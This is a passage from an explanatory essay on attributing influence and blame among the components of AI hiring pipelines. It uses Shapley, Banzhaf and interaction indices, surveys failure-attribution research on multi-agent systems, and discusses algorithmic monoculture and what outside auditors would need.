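The applicant loses 9 percentage points because of the error. If the auditor starts with the wrong date everywhere, correcting only the ranker's copy adds 1 point and correcting only the summariser's adds 2. The other 6 points appear only when both copies are correct, because a good page can't help unless the manager sees it, and her seeing it helps little if it is wrong.

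If the auditor instead starts with the correct date everywhere, giving only the ranker the wrong date causes a loss of 7 points, and giving only the summariser the wrong date causes a loss of 8. Both this calculation and the earlier one are correct, but the earlier one measures how much a repair along a single route would help, while this one measures how much an error along that route would harm. A company could quote the 1-point figure to show that its ranker hardly passes on the parser's mistakes, while an applicant's lawyer could quote the 7-point figure to argue the opposite.

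This method requires the auditor to control what each component receives. That is easy when the ranker and summariser are separate programs, but hard when one person reads a file and uses it for both tasks.

### Measuring joint effects

An *interaction index* measures what two components do together beyond what each does alone. Besner gives a formula that Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens used in 1999. The index equals the result with both components, minus the result with only the first, minus the result with only the second, plus the result with neither. For the two copies of the date, that is 10 − 2 − 3 + 1, or 6 points.

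When there are other components, the index averages this figure over all their possible outputs. In the original warehouse rule, the interaction between F and R1 is 1 if R2 outputs no, because an interview then requires both F and R1. It is 0 if R2 outputs yes, because F then doesn't need R1, so the average is +1/2. For R1 and R2, the average is −1/2. A positive figure means that two components need each other, and a negative figure means that either can replace the other.

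Interaction indices could help a regulator find the split filter. F1 and F2 each have a Banzhaf index of only 3/8, but their interaction is 3/4, equal to the original filter's Banzhaf index. The interaction between F1 and R1 is 1/4. The regulator would therefore have a reason to score F1 and F2 as one player, even if the vendor described them as separate products.

The vendor could respond by splitting the filter further, into three modules. The interaction between any two would then fall to 3/8, although the interaction among all three would be 3/4. A pipeline of 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so checking larger groups soon becomes a lot of work. A regulator would probably start with components that share a supplier or run one after another.

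Interaction indices also reveal effects that ordinary scores can miss completely. The pipeline described earlier tosses two coins and rejects an applicant if they land differently. Starting from two tails, turning coin A to heads causes a rejection, but if coin B is already heads, turning A to heads prevents one. These effects cancel out, so each coin's Shapley value is 0, even though the coins determine every result. Their interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

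### Choosing a baseline

All these measures compare the pipeline with a version in which some component is absent or different, and somebody has to choose that version. The Shapley calculation for F assumed that nobody gets an interview unless F approves them. But if the company switched the filter off, it might send everyone to the reviewers. For an applicant whom all three components approve, F's approval would then add nothing, so its Shapley value would be 0 instead of 2/3, and each reviewer's would be 1/2.

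The right baseline depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know whether the filter could have stopped them should compare its approval with a rejection. A company deciding whether to stop using the filter should compare it with whatever would replace it, such as a random sample of CVs or another firm's ranker.

Each component's share also depends on which changes the analyst allows. Halpern (2014) describes a vote in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes for the same candidate, only the first voter is a cause of the victory. If they can divide their votes, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the first could have split the eight votes evenly, leaving the second to decide the result. It would still be 1/2 if the second voter had one vote and the first had 1,000. Treating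 a ranker's output as a score instead of a yes or no could change the results in the same way.

The Banzhaf index also has a built-in baseline that gives every component an even chance of approving. Suppose F actually passes 2% of applicants and each reviewer would independently approve 25%. F's verdict then decides the outcome for about 44% of applicants, and R1's for 1.5%. At these rates F has 29 times as much influence as R1, compared with three times as much under the standard index.

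### The cost of the calculation

The number of combinations doubles with each added component. With 20 components, there are 1,048,576 ways to include some and leave out the rest. If each run took ten seconds, testing them all one after another would take about 121 days.

A faster alternative is to remove one component at a time from the full pipeline, but this tests very few combinations. If three models vote and all get the right answer, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so each scores zero, even though their Shapley values are 1/3 each. For models that vote between two answers, *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) replaces the long list of combinations with a formula. This works because models that cast the same vote have the same score, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of models.

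Pipelines with filters, summaries and people rarely have such a convenient structure, but auditors can estimate influence by sampling. For the Banzhaf index, they could pick 1,000 random combinations of the other components' verdicts and check whether changing one component's verdict changes the outcome in each. That takes 2,000 runs, or under six hours at ten seconds each, and usually gives an answer within about 3 percentage points, however many components there are. Sampling works less well for very small scores. In the filter with ten modules, each module would be decisive only once or twice in 1,000 trials.

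### Do the formulas measure fairness or blame?

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a result among components that always meets four conditions: components with equal effects get equal scores, a component with no effect gets zero, a component's score for two results combined is the sum of its scores for each, and all the scores add up to the total. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists some of these conditions. Anyone who accepts all four must accept the Shapley value, but this doesn't show that a court should accept the conditions.

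Suppose R1 reads an applicant's CV carefully and R2 approves it without opening it. Their verdicts have the same effect, so they get the same score, although most people would judge them differently. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) suggests that the requirement to divide up the whole result may also be inappropriate when components interact in ways that nobody can attribute to any one of them. Lehrer's condition about merging may then be more suitable, and only the Banzhaf index meets it.

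Averaging over every order also needs a defence, because in the real pipeline F always acts before the reviewers. If we counted only the two orders in which F comes first, a reviewer would complete the set both times, so F's Shapley value would be 0 and each reviewer's would be 1/2. That would mistakenly give all the credit to whoever acts last, like the manager who signs off. Including orders that never occur corrects this, but a component's score then doesn't describe any actual sequence of events.

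Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10, because that is the responsibility each should have expected to bear.

The parser's vendor could make a similar calculation. Suppose it believes that a misread date does no harm at half its customers, because they check dates by hand, and that at the other half the error alone would lose the applicant an interview. Its degree of blame for such an error is then 1/2. If it believed that every customer checked, its degree of blame would be 0, so a vendor could avoid blame by never asking. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may therefore care more about what someone should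 have known than about what they believed.

Even the degree of blame deliberately leaves out intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths from the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also means considering what else he could have done. The warehouse company could likewise accept that its filter has two-thirds of the influence and still argue that one manager cannot read 1,000 CVs. Ines would then have to show that the company could have used a fairer filter or at least checked the dates.

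## How well does measurement work on real systems?

To use the formulas in the previous section, an analyst must know what the pipeline would have done if one component had behaved differently. For the invented interview rule, the analyst could work this out from the rule itself. With a real system, the analyst usually starts with the records of one run and has to find out what would have happened otherwise.

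Most research on this problem concerns *failure attribution*, finding the component and the step that made a group of AI agents fail at a task. Measuring influence is broader, because a component can also be decisive in a run that succeeds, but the same methods work for both. Investigators can read the log, ask a model to read it, remove or replace a component, or rerun the system from a changed step. The later methods in this list generally give stronger evidence, but they require more access and computing time.

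### Reading the log

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid three experts to read 289 logs of AI agents that had failed at a task. The experts marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Logs from hand-built systems averaged 33 steps, and each one took an expert about half an hour. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

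The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept one that started by writing code. More careful reading would not settle these disagreements. In Ines's case, one reader could blame the parser for misreading her date, and another could blame the ranker for trusting a date that nobody had checked.

A log may also lack the evidence needed to find the cause of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures from a widely used collection of logs that record what each agent wrote but not what it was given. They concluded that a developer could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures. A log like this for Ruth would contain the summariser's page but not her CV, and nothing on the page would suggest that the CV mentioned a forklift licence.

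### Asking a model to name the faulty step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains those 184 failures and covers 127 multi-agent systems. Its annotators labelled each failure with one responsible agent and one decisive step, defined as the earliest step where a correction would have made the run succeed. The best method at the time identified the right agent in about half of the failures, but the right step in only about 14%.

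Scores have risen a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn each log into a map of which agent reused whose work. A second model then follows the map backwards from the failure and checks it against the log. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the method found the right step in 55.2% of failures from automatically assembled systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones. Across both groups, it found the right step in about 47% of failures and the right agent in about 69%.

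Part of the earlier weakness came from how researchers presented the logs. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, an older model, DeepSeek V3.2, improved from 19.8% to 45.2% on the automatically assembled systems. Opus 5 improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%, probably because it could already identify that structure in the raw log.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*DoVer*, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and found the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single right answer make models look worse than they are. When they ran a model several times and ranked the steps by how often it chose them, the result was much closer to the experts' combined ranking than a random ranking would be.

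Labels can also make a method look better than it is. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handle airline and retail customers. On some sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these runs the agent had given up, and the label in such cases goes by convention on the point where the agent stopped.

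Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for a step after which the task could no longer succeed. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), so many failures have no decisive step for any method to find. The share of failures with such a step ranged from 0% to 87.4% across the agents and tasks they examined. On failures of this kind, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

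On Who&When, the best rule of this kind scores 16% on the automatically assembled systems and 12% on the hand-built ones, so the 2026 methods are clearly using information in the logs. A method that is right half the time could help an engineer decide where to look first, but a court would need a more accurate one to divide fault between two vendors.

### Removing or replacing a component

An *ablation* test runs the system with a component removed or replaced and compares the results. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, scores each agent by masking its work and measuring how much the result gets worse. This avoids the heavy computation that exact Shapley values require but, as with the three agreeing voters, it can give a score of zero to components that can substitute for each other.

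Exact Shapley values are practical to compute when a system has only a few components. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies them to an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Four modules can combine in only 16 ways, so testing every combination on 100 tasks takes 1,600 runs.

Random variation in outputs also increases the number of runs needed. Suppose a module makes no difference, and the agent succeeds half the time with or without it. If a tester runs each version five times, the two success rates have a 34% chance of differing by at least 40 percentage points. To measure the difference to within about 10 points, the tester needs nearly 200 runs of each version. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also calls rerunning altered systems "expensive and unstable" for large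 workflows.

### Rerunning from a changed step

A tester can investigate a single outcome by restoring the system to the moment before a step, changing that step and letting the rest run again. For Ines, the tester would give the ranker the correct date and see whether she reaches the top 20. Ma and colleagues automated this process for teams of agents. Their system selects a suspected faulty step, edits the plan or message at that point and reruns the task. In their main experiments, it turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its proposed diagnoses. Sometimes several edits could each repair the same failure.

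A rerun can also succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding on any rerun and the replacements do nothing, at least one of five reruns will still succeed 41% of the time.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo to account for runs that would have succeeded on a retry without any repair. It replays the agent's original action at the chosen step, lets the agent continue, and subtracts that success rate from the rate after a repair. The tests used 62 failures in a simulated back office for an online shop. When runs were restarted at a random step with nothing changed, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Of the 13 models tested at choosing a repair, Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but the differences between models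 were too small to rank them reliably.

A successful repair may be weak evidence about which step caused a failure. In one of the failures, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five reruns, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five reruns, compared with none for the placebo. Because both changes helped, success after either one does not show that its step was the only cause.

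Diagnoses of single cases were also unstable. When Canale and Soulis asked the same model twice about the same failures, it chose the same step 74% of the time. Its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but the measured effect on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. An average over many cases may therefore be fairly reliable even when the explanation given to one applicant is not.

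### Sharing credit between steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) combines reruns with Shapley values. In one artificial test, a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, as they did in the original run. Each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. Redoing the first step and everything after it lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 9%, while redoing only the second lowers it to 30%. These reductions of 91 and 70 points add up to 161, although there are only 91 points to divide between the two steps.

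The exact Shapley value is 45.5 points for each of the two relevant steps. Shah's estimates were 44 and 45, and near zero for a third, irrelevant step. The method worked where the answer was known, but Shah validated it only on small artificial cases.

It would need many more reruns on a long run. The failures Canale and Soulis used averaged 66 steps. Trying 100 random orders of those steps, with five reruns each time a step is added, would take about 33,000 reruns. At one minute each, running them one after another would take about 23 days.

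Shah also offers a rule for finding a single important step that takes less computation. Redoing an early, harmless step also redoes the important step after it, so both may seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redoing it still makes a detectable difference, after which the outcome is more or less settled.

### Restoring the same situation

All these tests assume that the tester can restore the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked this assumption with 24 saved states of a test environment where tools failed at random. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

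The five copies of each state agreed with one another, so a tester who compared only the copies would have missed the differences from the original. The saved states left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final result of a task, and the test involved no language model, so it does not show how often bad copies lead to wrong explanations.

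Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. Shah notes that such models can give different answers to the same input even at settings meant to remove randomness. The tester then has to run both the original and the changed version many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

### Errors that later components repair or repeat

A pipeline may include a component that checks for earlier mistakes. If this checker misses an error it should have caught, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checker. Suppose the warehouse company added a date checker after the parser, and it missed the mistake in Ines's record. Under this rule, the decisive step would be the checker's, even though correcting either component would have saved her place. The label therefore includes a judgement about whose job it was to prevent the harm.

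Later components can also copy an error and so appear to have caused it. If one component gets a date wrong and the ranker, the summariser and a scheduling agent all copy it, the wrong date appears four times in the log, and the last appearance may be the easiest to notice. Bakish and colleagues built their maps partly to trace such errors to their source.

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset includes only runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

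Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined another benchmark that mixes the two. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but it did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones, which are the kind an auditor would face.

A program can check whether an agent in these benchmarks refunded the right amount, but not whether Ines deserved an interview. An auditor doesn't need to know that to measure influence. The auditor could correct the dates on all 1,000 CVs, rerun the ranker and count how many names in the top 20 change. The manager is harder to test because she will remember the first set of pages.

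### One component in many pipelines

A component with little influence on any one company's decisions can still have a large effect on a person who meets it everywhere. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to ten companies, and each company's parser misreads one CV in 100:

| | Ten parsers with independent errors | One shared parser |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings in total | About 100 | About 100 |
| People misread at least once | About 96 | About 10 |
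| People misread by all ten companies | Almost certainly none | About 10 |

Each of the ten companies would measure the same 99% accuracy whether they used separate parsers or shared one. If one company's separate parser misread Ines's CV, she could expect the other companies to read it correctly, but with a shared parser all ten would record two years of experience.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. Its possible result is *outcome homogenisation*, which Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, defines as the extent to which particular people or groups get negative outcomes from every decision-maker. To measure it, an analyst divides the share of people whom everyone rejects by the share that would be expected if the decisions were independent:

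homogenisation = share rejected by all / (rejection rate 1 × rejection rate 2 × … )

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they all follow the same ranker, 50% of applicants are rejected by all ten, and the measure, which is the ratio of this rate to the rate under independence, is 512. If five employers follow one ranker and five follow another, independent one, 25% are rejected by all ten.

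A high figure doesn't prove that the employers share a component. Suppose 40% of applicants lack a legally required licence, so all ten employers reject them, and each employer independently rejects one in six of the others. Each employer still rejects half of all applicants, but about 40% of applicants are rejected by all ten. This gives a figure of about 410 with no shared ranker. An analyst should therefore look separately at qualified applicants, or count only mistaken rejections.

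A low figure can also mislead. The warehouse company interviews five of every 1,000 applicants. Ten equally selective employers deciding independently would shut out 95.1% of applicants, and ten that shared a ranker would shut out 99.5%, so the measure would be only 1.05. But the number of applicants with at least one interview would fall from about 49 per 1,000 to five.

The effect of sharing components varies. Bommasani reports that sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation on tests of algorithmic fairness, usually more for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks), and depended on how developers adapted it. A shared foundation model is therefore a reason to compare two hiring tools' decisions, but it is not enough to predict them.

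### When every employer chooses the better ranker

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can cause harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and nothing unexpected happens. For example, suppose two employers each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. The order in which they pick is random. A ranker puts the excellent applicant first 65% of the time, and each employer's own reader does so 55% of the time. When either is wrong, the excellent applicant is equally likely to be ranked second or last.

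If both employers use the ranker, one of them hires the excellent applicant 82.5% of the time. If both use their own readers, the figure is 84.8%, because the second reader may notice someone the first overlooked. Yet each employer does better by switching to the ranker, whatever the other one does. Both may therefore adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

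Employers may not be able to avoid this by buying from different vendors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the more accurate models from different providers.

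Even partial agreement between models can shut out many people. Suppose ten employers use ten different models, and each model rejects half of applicants. For half of the applicants, all ten models give the same result, and for the rest, their results are independent. About 25% of applicants are then rejected by all ten, compared with 0.1% if the models were fully independent. Counting vendors would therefore overstate how many separate chances an applicant has.

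*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring. An audit of one employer could miss how large the gap becomes. If ten employers each reject 50% of group X and 55% of group Y, independent decisions would leave about 0.1% of X and 0.25% of Y rejected by all ten. With one shared ranker, those figures rise to 50% and 55%. The ratio between the two groups' rates is smaller with the shared ranker, but the difference grows from one or two people per 1,000 to 50.

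### The case for a shared component

Sharing also has advantages. In the parser example, ten people suffered when the companies shared one parser, compared with 96 when they used ten different ones. The vendor of a shared parser could find a fault once and correct it for every customer, and a regulator would have only one product to test. Ten small vendors might each have less money for testing, and a fault is harder to notice when it affects different people at every company.

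*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. In hiring, the number of vacancies gives that doubt some support. Suppose ten employers have 50 jobs in total for 1,000 applicants, and all make their first offers to the same five people. Those five can fill only five jobs, so the employers have to go further down the list, and 50 people are hired whether the employers use one ranker or ten. The shared ranker mostly changes who is left out, although the same people may be left out again next year. In lending, one person's loan need not use up another's, so a shared score could reduce the number of people who can borrow.

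The same paper finds arguments on both sides about whether a shared standard reduces people's control over their own prospects. If every employer applies the same standard, a rejected applicant has less chance of doing better elsewhere. But a single standard may be easier to learn, whether people want to improve or to game it.

The case for sharing is strongest if someone looks for faults and can make the vendor correct them. If Ines gets one employer to correct her record, the other nine will still have the wrong date unless the vendor learns of the mistake and fixes the parser.

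### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor of a single pipeline needs to see every component's inputs as well as its outputs. When Chen and colleagues gave a model complete logs, it identified the step that caused the failure in about 30% of cases. Without the inputs and the system description, it did so in 17%. Being able to rerun the system raised the figure only from about 30% to 33%, so an auditor who has to choose should probably ask for complete records first. But to measure influence directly, the auditor would need to change a component's output and run the rest of the pipeline.

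For many pipelines, the auditor needs to know what happened to the same people at different employers, and which components those employers used. In the warehouse case, different parties hold these things:

| What the auditor needs | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| The CVs, the top-20 rule and the final choices | The warehouse company |
| The ranker's code, past versions and test results | The ranker's vendor |
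| The exact model behind the summariser | The model's developer, which may have changed it since |
| The manager's reasons | The manager, if she wrote them down |
| Results for one person at many employers | A vendor that serves them all, for its own product only |

Outsiders can get some of this through the law. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, Ines could ask how an automated decision used her own data, but not how it treated the other 999 applicants. European authorities can demand a provider's reasons for claiming an exemption, though the main duties for high-risk hiring systems do not start until December 2027. The plaintiffs suing Workday obtained data through the court, but Workday says the data did not include applicants' ages.

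An auditor with no inside access can send invented applications, as Privacy International did with two recruitment platforms. To look for a shared parser, the auditor could send ten employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the layout of the dates. Recruiters have no reason to care about the layout, so if all ten employers favoured the same one, a shared parser would be a likely explanation. But at the warehouse company's interview rate, only about one in 200 average applications would lead to an interview, so the auditor would have to send thousands, which would take up recruiters' time. With access to the parser, the auditor could run the same pairs through it and compare the dates it recorded.
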